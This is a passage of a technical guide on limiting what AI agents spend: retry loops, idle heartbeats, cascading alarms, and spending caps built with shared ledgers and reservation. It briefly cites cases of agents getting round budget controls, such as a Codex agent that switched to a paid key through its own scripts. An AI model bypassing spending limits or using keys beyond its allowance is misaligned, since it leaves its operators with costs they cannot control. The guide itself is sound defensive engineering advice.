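Keeping failed attempts in the context can also make a retry less likely to succeed. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the problems that a small model got wrong. It solved 73.9% of them from a clean start, but only 39.1% when the request included the small model's failed reasoning. The test covered only 23 problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and it involved no tools or files. In another test, a small model's accuracy rose from 79% to 92.5% as its token budget grew fivefold, then fell to 82% at ten times the original budget. They attribute the fall to failed attempts accumulating in the context.

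Yang blames leftover history for Verdent's results as well. Yang's model matches the 81.2% figure almost exactly, but this is weak evidence because Yang used that figure to set one of the model's parameters. USEagent and OpenHands started each attempt afresh, yet their attempts were still far from independent. Yang attributes that to some tasks being harder than others, which could also explain much of Verdent's shortfall.

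An agent that forgets everything before a retry may repeat the same mistake. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) tested a model that had to pick the right tool from a list containing misleading ones. One plain retry raised the success rate from 50% to 57%, while a retry with the failed tool removed from the list raised it to 63%. Two retries that included the tool's output raised it to 70%, although part of that gain may come from the extra try. A sensible compromise is to clear the history but keep a short note of what the agent tried and how it failed.

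### Repeating an attempt or improving it

Once a check has failed, the agent can repeat the attempt with the same settings or pay for a better one. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared these options using recorded runs on 113 long programming tasks. They varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks, and kept the model itself the same. Each task got one attempt and, if that failed, one fresh retry. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task:

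| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol fails a task at low effort, retrying at high effort instead of low costs about $12 for each additional task solved. Using high effort for the first attempt too costs $73 for each further task solved. For Luna, starting at low effort saves little because it almost never solves these tasks.

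These results support changing something on the second attempt. They also depend on a reliable check, which many working systems lack, as Sun and colleagues note.

An agent can also repeat itself within a single attempt. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of runs in which it repeated actions without learning anything new, and 12% of other runs. The loops may cause failures, but hard tasks may also cause the loops. In either case, further repetition seems unlikely to be worth its cost.

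### Loops with no effective limit

All these limits depend on the developer putting them in the right place. In July 2026, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, reported on a search for agents whose code could loop forever. Their scanner reads a program without running it, in four steps:

1. It lists the model calls, tool calls, growing records such as message histories, and limits in the code.
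2. It draws a graph of which part can lead to which. This includes links that the developer never wrote out, such as a framework calling a tool registered elsewhere.
3. It looks for paths that return to their starting point and pass through a costly call or a growing record.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's answer doesn't count, because the model may never give the answer needed.

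The researchers scanned 6,549 open-source agent projects and found 340 possible loops. A language model discarded those that looked harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers checked each of these and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls without a limit (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14).

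One of the confirmed cases, from a project called LiteRAG, combines two kinds of retry. Its planner asks a model for a plan, tries to read the answer, and then decides whether to accept the plan. In simplified form, the code works like this:

```
success = False
while not success:            # until a plan is accepted
    while not success:        # until an answer is readable
        answer = ask_model()
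        success = is_readable(answer)
    if plan_is_rejected(answer):
        success = False
```

The inner loop calls the model again if the answer is unreadable. If the plan is readable but unacceptable, the last line sends the program back to the start. Neither loop counts its calls.

Suppose a developer notices the unreadable answers and limits the inner loop to three tries. If the model then writes readable plans that the program always rejects, the inner loop succeeds on its first try every time, so it never reaches its limit and the outer loop runs forever. The solution is to start one counter before both loops, add one at every model call and never reset it. Hou and colleagues describe the same problem in agents with a maximum number of turns. If an evaluator can restart the agent after each failure, the agent gets a fresh set of turns each time.

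In another confirmed case, an assistant published by NVIDIA has a retry loop that can grow more expensive with each attempt. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds an instruction to give a real one and sends the request again, so each failure makes the next request longer.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share of agents with the problem could be higher. The scanner covers only Python programs built with eight frameworks, and it can't detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. The researchers also tried two other methods, but only on the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a possible loop. When they reviewed the extra warnings from these methods, they found seven failures that the scanner had missed. The language model's filtering also varied between runs, with two repeat runs keeping only 64 and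 60 of the 68 failures.

The share of agents whose costs actually run away could also be lower. The researchers showed that the code allows an endless loop but not that one ever happened, so their study is better evidence of where limits are missing than of how often this costs money. Most models eventually return a readable answer, and a timeout or spending limit outside the code could stop a loop that doesn't end by itself.

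An agent with retry limits can still write a program without them. In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that an app-building agent put a paid model call in a loop whose exit condition was never met, and that they received a large bill in June 2026. The post includes neither the code nor the amount, so outsiders can't check the account. If the account is accurate, no retry limit inside the agent would have helped, because the finished app made the calls.

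## Limiting work that the agent starts by itself

Retry limits cover work that somebody asked for. Many agents also start work on their own, for example to check whether a build has finished or an urgent email has arrived. A wake-up is a model call started by a timer or the agent's own schedule, without a new request from a person.

Some agents repeatedly check whether anything needs attention, which programmers call polling. Some do this at fixed intervals. OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, prompts its model to check every 30 minutes by default, according to its *Heartbeat* documentation. Others choose when to check next, such as Claude Code, which can pick a delay of between one minute and one hour after each check, according to Anthropic's *Scheduled tasks*.

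### Why an idle agent spends money

A check that finds nothing still makes the model read its whole context. The daily input cost is:

daily cost = wake-ups per day × tokens of context × input price

At the expensive model's illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 48 wake-ups a day with 120,000 tokens of context each cost $57.60. Each check usually adds to the history. If it adds 2,000 tokens, the first day costs $80.16 and the second, which starts with 216,000 tokens, costs $126.24.

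Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, simulated an agent that checked a remote job every 15 minutes. For a 24-hour job, an agent that kept its full history used 152,025 tokens, while one that saw only the current status used 11,881. When an ordinary script watched the job instead and started the agent only when the job finished, the agent used 212 tokens. The task was trivial and the model small, so the ratios are more informative than the totals.

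Caching rarely helps with half-hourly checks. Khailo (2026), in *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays*, found that Anthropic's five-minute cache still held every tested prompt after five minutes and none after six. OpenAI's cache held about half after 15 to 20 minutes and none after 30. If each wake-up stores the history in the cache again at 1.25 times the normal price, the $57.60 becomes $72.

Waking more often can therefore cost less. Reading the same history every four minutes keeps Anthropic's cache warm, and the 360 cached reads a day cost $43.20, though that is still a lot for an agent with nothing to do. Khailo calculates that keeping the cache warm saves money for pauses of roughly 6 to 46 minutes, and that letting it expire is cheaper for longer ones.

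### The OpenClaw heartbeat

In early 2026, an OpenClaw user posted on X about a night when heartbeat checks cost $18.75. At each heartbeat, OpenClaw sent about 120,000 tokens to Claude Opus, mainly to check whether it was daytime yet. It made about 25 checks at roughly $0.75 each. The user appears to be Benjamin De Kraker, whom Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* names in its account of the case.

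That price works out to $6.25 per million tokens, which is what Anthropic charges to store text in its cache on a model that costs $5 per million input tokens. The cache probably expired between checks, so each check stored the history again.

Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) also mentions people losing $20 overnight to a misconfigured heartbeat, which may be the same case retold. The cost can arise without a misconfiguration, because OpenClaw's current defaults still send the full conversation history with every heartbeat.

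### ThakiCloud's $705 day

ThakiCloud, the company whose scheduled jobs could move permanently to Opus, reports a much larger bill for 1 June 2026, when its nine Opus sessions cost $705 in total. One monitoring session accounted for $381 of that. It lasted 9.4 hours and took 1,145 turns, with 138 wake-ups that the agent scheduled itself. All 18 subagents that day ran on the cheaper Sonnet.

The monitoring session woke about every four minutes, and each wake-up led to about eight turns and cost $2.76. That interval is short enough to keep the cache from expiring, which fits ThakiCloud's statement that cache misses were not the problem. Reading 195 million cached tokens still made up 42% of the day's cost. The company also found that its agents read one file ten times and ran the command to change folders 153 times.

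The company's two accounts differ on where the $705 comes from. One calls it an estimate, while ThakiCloud's *LLM Cost Routing Guardrails in Practice* says it appeared on Anthropic's billing dashboard. An estimate is more likely, because the figure matches the price list in the second account. The 195 million cached tokens made up 42% of the $705, or about $1.50 per million, which is the price on that list. The same list gives Opus an input price of $15 per million tokens, but the heartbeat case and CloudZero's comparison of models both imply about $5. If ThakiCloud used an old price list, the real bill may have been nearer $235.

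The explanations of the cause don't fully agree either. The first account attributes the cost partly to subagents with no model setting, although they ran on Sonnet, while the second attributes it to a long history that Opus read repeatedly. The main session is the more likely cause. A month-long audit also attributed 90.3% of $4,691 in spending to main sessions on Opus. But the audit's figures are rough, because the two savings it identifies, $3,388 and $1,533, add up to more than the total spending.

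### Long histories and frequent wake-ups

ThakiCloud concludes that frequency matters more than price, but another OpenClaw user made the heartbeat less frequent and found that the bill barely changed. According to the usage logs, several daily jobs and some group chat replies each used more tokens than the heartbeat. Each call resent a history that had grown for days or weeks, because OpenClaw shortened histories only when they approached the model's limit, and these never did.

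The user then reset the old sessions, removed a duplicated daily task and cut the heartbeat from every four hours to once a day. Token use fell from about 2.2 million a day to 256,000. The number of calls halved, from 14 to 7, but the average call used less than a quarter as many tokens, so shorter histories accounted for most of the reduction. These figures compare only two days, and the histories will grow again. Still, they are a good reason to break down token use by session before changing a timer.

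### When an agent's work raises more alarms

Agents can also start in response to events, such as an alarm or a changed record. If an agent's own actions count as events, it can keep restarting itself. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company workflows, gives an example. A new incident starts an agent, which writes a plan in the incident's notes. The change to the notes starts the agent again, and it writes another plan.

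The workflow company Pipefy reported a real loop of this kind, but not its cost. An automation kept triggering itself and disrupted the company's AI features until staff turned it off. Loops can also involve several agents, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where each agent's posts give the others more to read. Notebookcheck mentions users who paid $8 every half hour, or $384 a day, for agents to read new posts there.

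Escalation can make such a loop more expensive and more harmful. *Use Tiered Claude Model Escalation for Cost-Optimized Monitoring* describes the three tiers of Claude Ops, an agent that looks after servers. Haiku checks the servers every hour but can't change anything. Each check costs about 1 to 5 cents, compared with at least 50 cents for a top model. If Haiku finds a problem, it passes its findings to Sonnet, which can make safe repairs such as restarting a service. If Sonnet fails, Opus takes over and can redeploy services or repair databases.

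This is a sensible design, because the model that runs most often can do the least damage. But the permissions that let the expensive models fix problems also let them cause new ones. Suppose Haiku flags a payment service as slow, and Sonnet restarts it. The restart triggers alarms in three services that depend on it. Sonnet restarts those too, which causes more failures, and Opus then redeploys the whole group. Chen, Pham and McAlister, writing for the monitoring company Elastic, warn that automatic restarts after false alarms make a monitoring system harm the infrastructure it watches.

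An agent's spending can also set off billing alarms. D3 Security's *The Hidden Cost of "AI on Every Alert"*, a vendor's blog post, describes a case in which Google Cloud's alarms went off within days of moving work to an agent. If another agent investigated such alarms, the extra spending could create more work for it.

The cost depends on how many new alarms each investigation causes. If that number averages r, and r is below 1, one original alarm leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − r) investigations in total, the same formula as for retries without a limit.

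If each investigation costs $24.60, like the forty-step task on the expensive tier, an average of 0.5 new alarms per investigation leads to two investigations in total and a bill of $49.20. An average of 0.9 leads to ten investigations and $246. At 1 or more, the total has no limit. With an average of 1.5, the first alarm and ten further rounds cost about $4,200.

The hourly schedule slows this down in Claude Ops. The agent also has cooldowns, which allow two restarts per service every four hours and one redeployment per service a day. However, Claude Ops' *ADR-0029*, a later design document, points out that only the model's instructions enforce these limits. The model has to read a file of past repairs, and it can exceed the limits if it ignores or misreads the file. *ADR-0029* proposes enforcing the limits in ordinary code.

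The counters also reset when a service recovers. If a few healthy minutes are enough to reset them, a service that keeps failing and recovering never reaches its limit. Counting all restarts in the past four hours, even if the service recovered in between, would avoid this. The agent also needs a limit on total restarts, because twenty services could each stay within their own limit and still restart 240 times a day in total.

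OpenClaw limits wake-ups from events to one every 30 seconds, with a further pause if five start within a minute. This prevents bursts but still allows 2,880 wake-ups a day, which would cost $3,456 at the expensive model's price if each used 120,000 tokens of context. Turning off the heartbeat's timer doesn't stop these wake-ups.

### Cheaper ways to wait

Changing the model, the context or the trigger can make waiting much cheaper. The table shows the daily input cost of half-hourly checks without caching. The last row assumes that ordinary code makes the checks and finds two changes a day that need a model:

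| How the agent checks | Daily input cost |
|---|---|
| Expensive model, 120,000 tokens | $57.60 |
| Cheap model, 120,000 tokens | $5.76 |
| Expensive model, 5,000 tokens | $2.40 |
| Cheap model, 5,000 tokens | $0.24 |
| Code, then expensive model with 120,000 tokens | $2.40 |

Ordinary code is usually the best starting point, since a script can check whether a price or file has changed for almost nothing. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), which runs machine-learning experiments, makes no model calls while an experiment is running. It costs an estimated $0.08 to $0.16 a day, compared with $1.60 for an agent that polls. Polling during 15 idle hours accounts for $0.94 of the $1.60.

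Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, tested a similar approach on 100 tasks that involved watching mock websites. One version of the agent could pause for a chosen time and then look again. The other had a tool that compared the page's text every second and called a model only when something had changed. On tasks lasting up to 40 minutes, the results with GPT-5.4 were:

| | Timed pauses | Waiting for a change |
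|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Tasks completed | 56 | 69 |
| Median reaction time | 38.9 seconds | 54.8 seconds |

The agent with timed pauses often waited only 5 or 10 seconds, and most of its failures came from giving up before the event happened. But in a ten-minute version, it did better on tasks that required opening messages or pages to find new information, completing 60% of them compared with 50%. Code that watches a page can't detect a change that appears somewhere else.

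A trigger can also miss the event it was meant to catch. *HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lets models write statistical triggers for data from wearable health devices. The triggers cut token use by a factor of 49 to 121 compared with polling. Detection improved with two of the four models and got worse with the other two. These detection rates count only cases in which a trigger fired, so they leave out anomalies that the triggers missed.

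The Claude Ops designers rejected scripts as a first check because scripts are fragile, need maintenance and can't interpret ambiguous signs such as a slight slowdown. These objections are reasonable, but a developer can still run a script every few minutes and use a cheap model once a day to look for problems the script doesn't cover.

Hunt and colleagues also tested a small model that matched finished jobs to agents waiting for them. It never woke the wrong agent, but it missed 9 of 250 matches. An agent that waits only for a signal will wait forever if the signal never comes, so it also needs a deadline or an occasional timed check.

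In the example above, when a model has to make the check, shortening the context saves more than switching to a cheaper model. OpenClaw can start each heartbeat in a fresh session, which cuts token use per heartbeat from about 100,000 to between 2,000 and 5,000. The model then no longer knows what happened earlier. The agent can keep a short file with the last known state and any instructions that still apply, but Hunt and colleagues found that such a file replaces the history only if it lists the facts the agent will need.

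A cheap model may miss a subtle fault, as Claude Ops acknowledges of Haiku. In OpenClaw, a smaller model used for a check can also remain selected for the next ordinary conversation, where its context limit may be too low. Running the check in its own session avoids this.

### Expiry dates, duplicate alarms and separate budgets

People forget about scheduled checks, so each should have an expiry date. Claude Code deletes recurring tasks in a session after seven days. By then, a half-hourly check with a constant 120,000 tokens of context would have cost $403.20 at the expensive model's price. Expiry also stops useful monitors, so the owner should get a warning beforehand. Renewal should require a person, because an agent that can create its own schedules could otherwise replace each expired task.

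Grouping repeated alarms reduces the number of investigations. CNCF (2026), a cloud software organisation, published one team's account of reducing about 40 daily alarms to 12 investigations by grouping alarms from the same workload. Each investigation cost about 4 cents, but at $24.60 each, the same grouping would cut the daily cost from $984 to about $295.

*AlertGuardian* (2026) filters out noisy alarms with small models before a language model processes the rest, then improves the alarm rules so that the noise doesn't return. But a filter can hide a new fault that resembles an old one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) warns that automatic suppression can gradually hide more than intended, and that attackers may exploit the gaps. The system should therefore use repeated alarms to update the open investigation instead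 of discarding them, and should alert a person if their number rises sharply.

Each action the agent takes should carry a label that identifies its run, so that the system can attach any alarms the action causes to that run instead of starting another agent. The system shouldn't discard these alarms, because they may show that a repair has failed.

Background work also needs its own budget, or it can use up money meant for people's requests. Augmented Thinker, a personal blog, attributes unexplained model changes in OpenClaw to heartbeats using up a quota. ThakiCloud sells a router that switches to Sonnet after a customer spends 70% of the monthly budget and to Haiku after 90%. If background work shared that budget, a forgotten monitor could move everybody's work to a weaker model.

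A monitor that normally needs two expensive investigations a day, at $24.60 each, might get a daily budget of $50. That leaves 80 cents for short checks on the cheap model. Every wake-up should count towards that budget and towards the limits of the run that scheduled it. Otherwise, each wake-up gets a new allowance of steps and retries.

The main drawback is that a serious outage can raise many alarms and exhaust the budget just when monitoring matters most. The checks in ordinary code should therefore keep running after the money runs out and contact a person directly. The system should also record why the agent has stopped, because people may otherwise take its silence as a sign that everything is working. Hunt and colleagues describe a system that records the reason when an account runs out of quota.

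## Setting a spending cap that holds

A budget for background work only helps if a spending cap blocks further calls once the money runs out. An alert reports the spending but doesn't stop it. A cap can still fail if it counts only part of the bill, relies on outdated figures or lets several calls through at once.

### What to count

Many agent frameworks limit the number of steps, which is easy to build but controls spending poorly. Khan ran a retry loop under the step limits of three popular frameworks and compared the cost with a budget of about half a cent. The worst overshoot, on an Anthropic model, was 1,395% of the budget. A cap should therefore be set in dollars, with a step limit as a second check.

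The dollar total should include everything the agent can buy. Model calls are usually the largest item, but web searches and other paid tools have their own fees. An agent with access to a cloud account can also rent machines, as the DN42 agent did.

Rented machines are harder to count toward a spending cap than calls because they keep costing money after the agent has finished. One solution is to give each machine a fixed shutdown time and deduct its full cost from the budget at the start. A machine that costs $2 an hour and shuts down after 24 hours would use $48 of the budget as soon as the agent rents it.

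Another solution is to restrict which machines the agent can rent. In InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the consultant Tobias Schmidt recommends account rules that block large machines, plus an alarm that goes off when the log records a new machine. AWS logs a new machine within minutes, but its cost can take a day to appear in the billing data.

### Whose spending to limit

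A cap can apply to a run, a user, a key or project, or a whole organisation. Each scope leaves a gap:

| Scope | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One task that loops or grows | Too many ordinary runs |
| User | One careless or hostile person | Work with no user, such as wake-ups |
| Key or project | Everything that uses the key, including stray scripts | Spending through other keys |
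| Organisation | The provider's whole bill | Other providers' bills |

Microsoft argues that budgets should be set mainly per run. Most gateways (programs that pass calls on to providers) set them by key or team and can't identify which calls belong to the same task, especially if a run uses several keys. Attaching a run number to every call, including those made by subagents, solves this.

A run budget still needs to be backed by a spending cap on the key or project. The Codex agent that switched to a paid key did so through separate scripts. A budget inside the agent's software would not have counted what those scripts spent, but a limit on the key would have. OpenAI now offers limits on keys, according to its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*.

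A spending limit's scope can differ from what its name suggests. In Anthropic's gateway for its Claude apps, an organisation-wide cap sets a default limit for each person, not a shared total, so a cap of $500 a month in a company with 200 developers allows $100,000 a month. A spending limit on the default workspace of an Anthropic account may not count some use of Claude Code or of agents that Anthropic hosts. OpenAI keeps the budget for a company's ChatGPT workspace separate from spending on its paid programming service.

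Some services don't offer a spending cap at the level a developer needs. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, has no cap for individual users. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes two ways to build one. The first costs about $3.50 a month and uses exact bills that arrive an hour late. The second costs about $15.50 a month and works almost immediately.

### Where to enforce the cap

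The simplest place to enforce a cap is the agent's own code, which can check total spending in memory before each call. But that total doesn't include spending by other copies of the agent, which have their own memory, and a script that the agent writes can skip the check.

A shared ledger, which is a single record of spending that every process reads and updates, solves the first problem. It is usually kept in a database. A gateway helps with the second problem, provided that it holds the provider's keys and the agent can't find other keys the way the Codex agent did.

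The provider's cap is the hardest to bypass because it applies to every call on the account, whichever program makes it. But it covers only that provider and usually limits spending per calendar month, so it can't stop one bad run early. The best arrangement combines a run budget in a shared ledger, a gateway that holds the keys, and a provider cap in case both fail.

A spending cap also needs a rule for when the ledger is unavailable. By default, if Anthropic's gateway can't reach its database within two seconds, it lets the call through and logs a warning. This keeps people working during an outage but turns off the cap. For agents that run unattended, the stricter setting is safer because it refuses calls until the database returns.

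### What the providers' controls do

The table shows what the main controls did in late 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google's *Billing* for the Gemini models, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, and AWS's pages on Budgets and its new project spend limits.

| Control | At the limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a message | No figure given |
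| OpenAI hard limit | Refuses calls | Not instant, slight overshoot |
| Anthropic spend limit | Refuses calls | No figure given |
| Gemini project cap | Refuses calls | Up to about 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Refuses new calls to one service in one project | Not instant, no figure given |
| AWS Budgets | Sends a message, can also trigger an action | Updates typically 8 to 12 hours apart |
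| AWS project spend limit | Pauses the whole project | No figure given |

Several of these caps are new, so older advice that a provider offers only alerts may be out of date. Google announced the Gemini project caps in March 2026 (Stephen and Babar, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, 2026). The Google Cloud caps became generally available only in November and cover just four services (InfoQ, *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets*, 2026). AWS announced its project limit in September but has released it to only some customers.

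OpenAI's settings are easy to misread because a monthly spending limit does not stop spending until somebody also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". This might explain why the Codex developer's account was billed $812.47 despite a $600 limit, though the developer's post isn't enough to confirm it.

What such a setting does can also change. According to OpenAI's settings page, as quoted by Willison (2024), calls above a project's budget would be rejected. But a forum post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, describes a project budget that did not block calls. The only way to be sure that a limit works is to set a very low one in a test project and exceed it.

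### What a delay costs

A late cap overshoots by roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. The table applies two delays to earlier cases, assuming that each agent kept spending at its average rate:

| Case | Average rate | 10 minutes late | 12 hours late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex agent with a paid key | $453 a day | $3 | $227 |
| DN42 agent | $6,531 a day | $45 | $3,266 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 an hour | $8,333 | $600,000 |

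A ten-minute delay hardly matters for the Codex agent, but a control using figures half a day old is useless against the accounting agent. Google Cloud advises setting a cap slightly below the true maximum to allow for the delay, but an agent that spends quickly needs a much larger margin.

A rate limit, which restricts how many calls or tokens an account can use per minute, makes the overshoot more predictable. On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 500,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute on Fable 5.2. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, that costs $8 a minute, so a cap that acts ten minutes late overshoots by about $80. On the highest standard tier, the same delay costs $640. Cached input doesn't count towards the limit, so its cost is added to these figures. A developer can also set lower rate limits for a single workspace, which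 is an easy way to slow down background agents.

Calls already in progress also add to the bill. Google Cloud lets them finish after the cap takes effect, and Google warns that agent sessions and batch jobs may run past a Gemini project cap.

Finally, the agent has to recognise when a request has been refused because of a spending limit. When an account reaches the maximum spend for its tier, Anthropic returns the same type of error as for a temporary rate limit, but without a waiting time, and retries fail until the next month. An agent that treats this as an outage may switch to another provider, whose charges the cap doesn't cover. The program should read the detailed error code and end the run if the cause is a spending limit.

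### Counting afterwards or reserving first

With most simple budgets, the program checks that the total is below the cap, sends the call, and adds the cost only when the answer arrives. This works badly when several calls run at once.

Suppose a run has a $20 cap and has spent $19.99. Ten subagents each prepare a call that will read 100,000 tokens and write 8,000 on the illustrative expensive tier, which costs $1.40 per call. All ten see that the total is below $20 and send their calls. The run spends $33.99, even though every check worked as written.

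Reservation avoids this by setting aside a call's worst-case cost before the program sends it:

1. Calculate the most the call could cost, from its input tokens and the maximum output the program will allow.
2. Add that amount to everything already spent or reserved. If the sum exceeds the cap, refuse the call or make it wait. Otherwise, record the reservation.
3. Send the call.
4. When the answer arrives, replace the reservation with the actual cost and release the rest.
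5. If the call fails or times out, keep the reservation until the provider's records show what it charged.

The second step must be a single operation that no other call can interrupt. Otherwise, two calls could both read the same available balance before either reserves money from it.

In the example, a reservation system blocks all ten calls because only one cent is left. If the run had spent $15 instead, three calls could start, reserving $4.20 in total, and seven would wait. If those three produced less output than expected and cost $1.10 each, $1.70 would remain and a fourth could start.

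Counting the cost after each call is good enough for some agents. The overshoot is at most the number of calls in progress multiplied by the cost of the most expensive one. In the running example, an agent that makes one call at a time overshoots by about $1 at the fortieth step on the expensive tier. But a thousand subagents that start together could overshoot by $225 on their first calls alone.

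Anthropic's gateway counts spending after it occurs, so a developer with many parallel agents could exceed a cap by a similar margin. Its prices are also estimates. If it doesn't recognise a model, it uses default prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which would count only half the cost of a model priced at $10 and $50.

### Two agents with the same budget

While testing its cost-control system, Microsoft found a bug that reservation alone would not have fixed. A research agent passed its findings to a second agent, which summarised them. The two agents shared a $2 budget for the run, but they ran as separate processes and each kept its own total, starting from zero. Together they could spend $4 without failing a budget check. The system had passed every test despite this bug.

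Microsoft moved the total into a shared ledger. If the research agent spends $1.90, the summariser now starts with 10 cents. By default, however, each process reads a local copy of the ledger and updates the shared one after each call, which is faster but means the copies briefly differ. A strict check requires contacting the shared ledger before every call. The extra time is small for an agent that already waits several seconds for each answer.

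Khan tested a related mistake, in which three subagents share one budget but don't coordinate their checks. The budget was $60 and each call cost $23 (both amounts are multiplied by 100,000 for readability; the real ones were fractions of a cent). Each subagent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 trials, all three checks passed before any cost was recorded, so spending reached $69.

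Three alternatives stayed within budget in every trial. Two used a lock, which lets only one subagent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it. One was written in Python and the other in Rust, and the Rust version used a much shorter prompt that cost only $1 per call. Both reserved $31 per call, so one subagent ran and the other two stopped. The third alternative divided the budget among the subagents in advance. Each got $20, less than the reservation, so none ran. When Khan raised the budget to $100, each got $33 and all three ran.

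These trials show how the mistake works but don't measure how common it is. Khan wrote the faulty code for the experiment and set the model to give nearly the same answer each time, so the 30 trials are close to one trial repeated.

A safe budget can also leave money unused. In the Python version with a lock, the first call released $8 when it finished, leaving $37. That was enough for another subagent, which would have run if the program had made it wait instead of refusing it. Dividing the budget keeps subagents from competing for money, but one may run out while another has money left. A shared total with a queue is usually better, perhaps with a maximum for each subagent so that one can't take everything.

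Khan's own software prevents the mistake differently, using a feature of Rust that lets only one part of a program own a budget at a time. Code that copies a budget or spends it twice won't compile. This protects against careless programming, but most agents are written in Python, and the protection doesn't extend to a second process.

For a single agent, Khan's software held a two-cent cap no better than a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates before each call. Neither ever overshot. Khan also tested five existing controls: three step limits, a budget check inside the agent and LiteLLM's gateway. All five overshot in every trial. Microsoft's post now cites a LiteLLM feature for reserving spending, so current versions of LiteLLM may do better.

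A reviewer can test for all of these mistakes for a few dollars by setting a $1 run budget and starting ten calls at once from two separate processes, with a combined cost of several dollars. If the total ends above $1, the budget has one of the faults described here.

### How much to reserve

A reservation has to cover the worst case, so it is usually much larger than the actual cost. Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times what calls cost. In one test with a five-cent cap, the program completed 22 of 40 small tasks, refused the other 18 and spent 4.04 cents. Each call cost less than a fifth of a cent, but the program reserved about a cent for each, so it stopped when slightly less than a cent remained.

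With one agent, this wastes at most one reservation at the end of the budget. Large reservations cause a bigger problem when they limit parallel work. The fortieth call of the running example costs $1.01 on the expensive tier. If the program allows up to 32,000 output tokens, it must reserve $2.58, so a $20 budget allows only seven such calls at once. Lowering the maximum to 4,000 tokens reduces the reservation to $1.18 and allows sixteen. But a maximum that is too low will cut answers short, and the agent may then retry, which adds to the cost.

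Better estimates of the input also help. Khan found that counting the tokens exactly before each call brought reservations close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds per call. An adaptive estimate added no delay but typically reserved about twice the actual cost. Caching makes the gap between reserved and actual cost look larger, because a safe estimate assumes the cache will miss.

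Many models write out reasoning that the user never sees but still pays for, and this can break the guarantee. Khan warns that the maximum output a program sets may not limit this text, in which case the worst-case cost is unknown. Early estimates of how much to reserve for it have been wrong by a factor of ten. The provider's settings for reasoning effort or length are then the main control, and the reservation is only a backup. To test a model for this problem, a developer can set a low maximum, ask a hard question and check whether the bill shows more output tokens than that maximum.

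The ledger may also record the wrong cost after a call. Khan cites bug reports of incomplete usage figures, and the usage for a cancelled answer may never arrive. A price rise during a run would also make the total too low. Comparing the ledger with the provider's bill each day should reveal these errors, but only after the money is spent.

### Choosing the amount

There is little research on how to choose a cap. Microsoft suggests scaling a run's budget to its value, so that an important task gets more than an exploratory one, but says nobody has yet built this into a working system. Past costs and a rough estimate of the result's value are enough to set a first cap.

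The costs used to set the cap should come from runs that produced a useful result, separated by type of task. In the running example, a successful run costs $2.46 if the cheap model finishes it and $27.06 if the task escalates. At a 20% escalation rate, the average is $7.38. A cap of twice that, $14.76, would stop every escalated run partway through and waste the money already spent on it. A $30 cap lets both kinds of run finish, with room for the last reservation.

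Real costs are even more uneven. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, a cap of ten times the mean would still have stopped at least one session in a hundred. For work like this, requiring a person's approval above a lower threshold is better than a single hard limit. Runs stopped by the cap should also stay in the records, or the next estimate will leave out expensive tasks.

The spending cap should not exceed the value of the result, so a $30 budget makes no sense for a correct answer worth only $20. A $20 cap doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent would switch to the expensive model, spend most of the money and stop before finishing. It is better to keep the agent on the cheap model for that kind of task and set the cap at about $5.

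Per-run caps also don't control total daily spending. A thousand runs a day would normally cost $7,380, but a $30 cap on each would allow $30,000. A daily alert at $9,000 would go off if the escalation rate rose from 20% to about 27%, and a hard cap at $15,000 would take effect at about 51%. Both thresholds should scale with the number of tasks, since a busy day costs more even at the normal escalation rate.

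A daily cap is much safer than a monthly cap that allows the same total spending. Thirty normal days cost $221,400, and a monthly cap of that amount would let one bad night use up all of it. The caps that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer on their APIs are monthly, so a daily cap usually needs a gateway or ledger.

AWS sets a minimum for a project's spending limit. The limit can't be lower than $20 or an estimate of the month's likely spending, whichever is higher. This prevents people from shutting down a project by accident. But a high bill in the previous month raises the minimum, so a customer who has just had a runaway bill may find it harder to set a low limit.

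### Caps that did not hold

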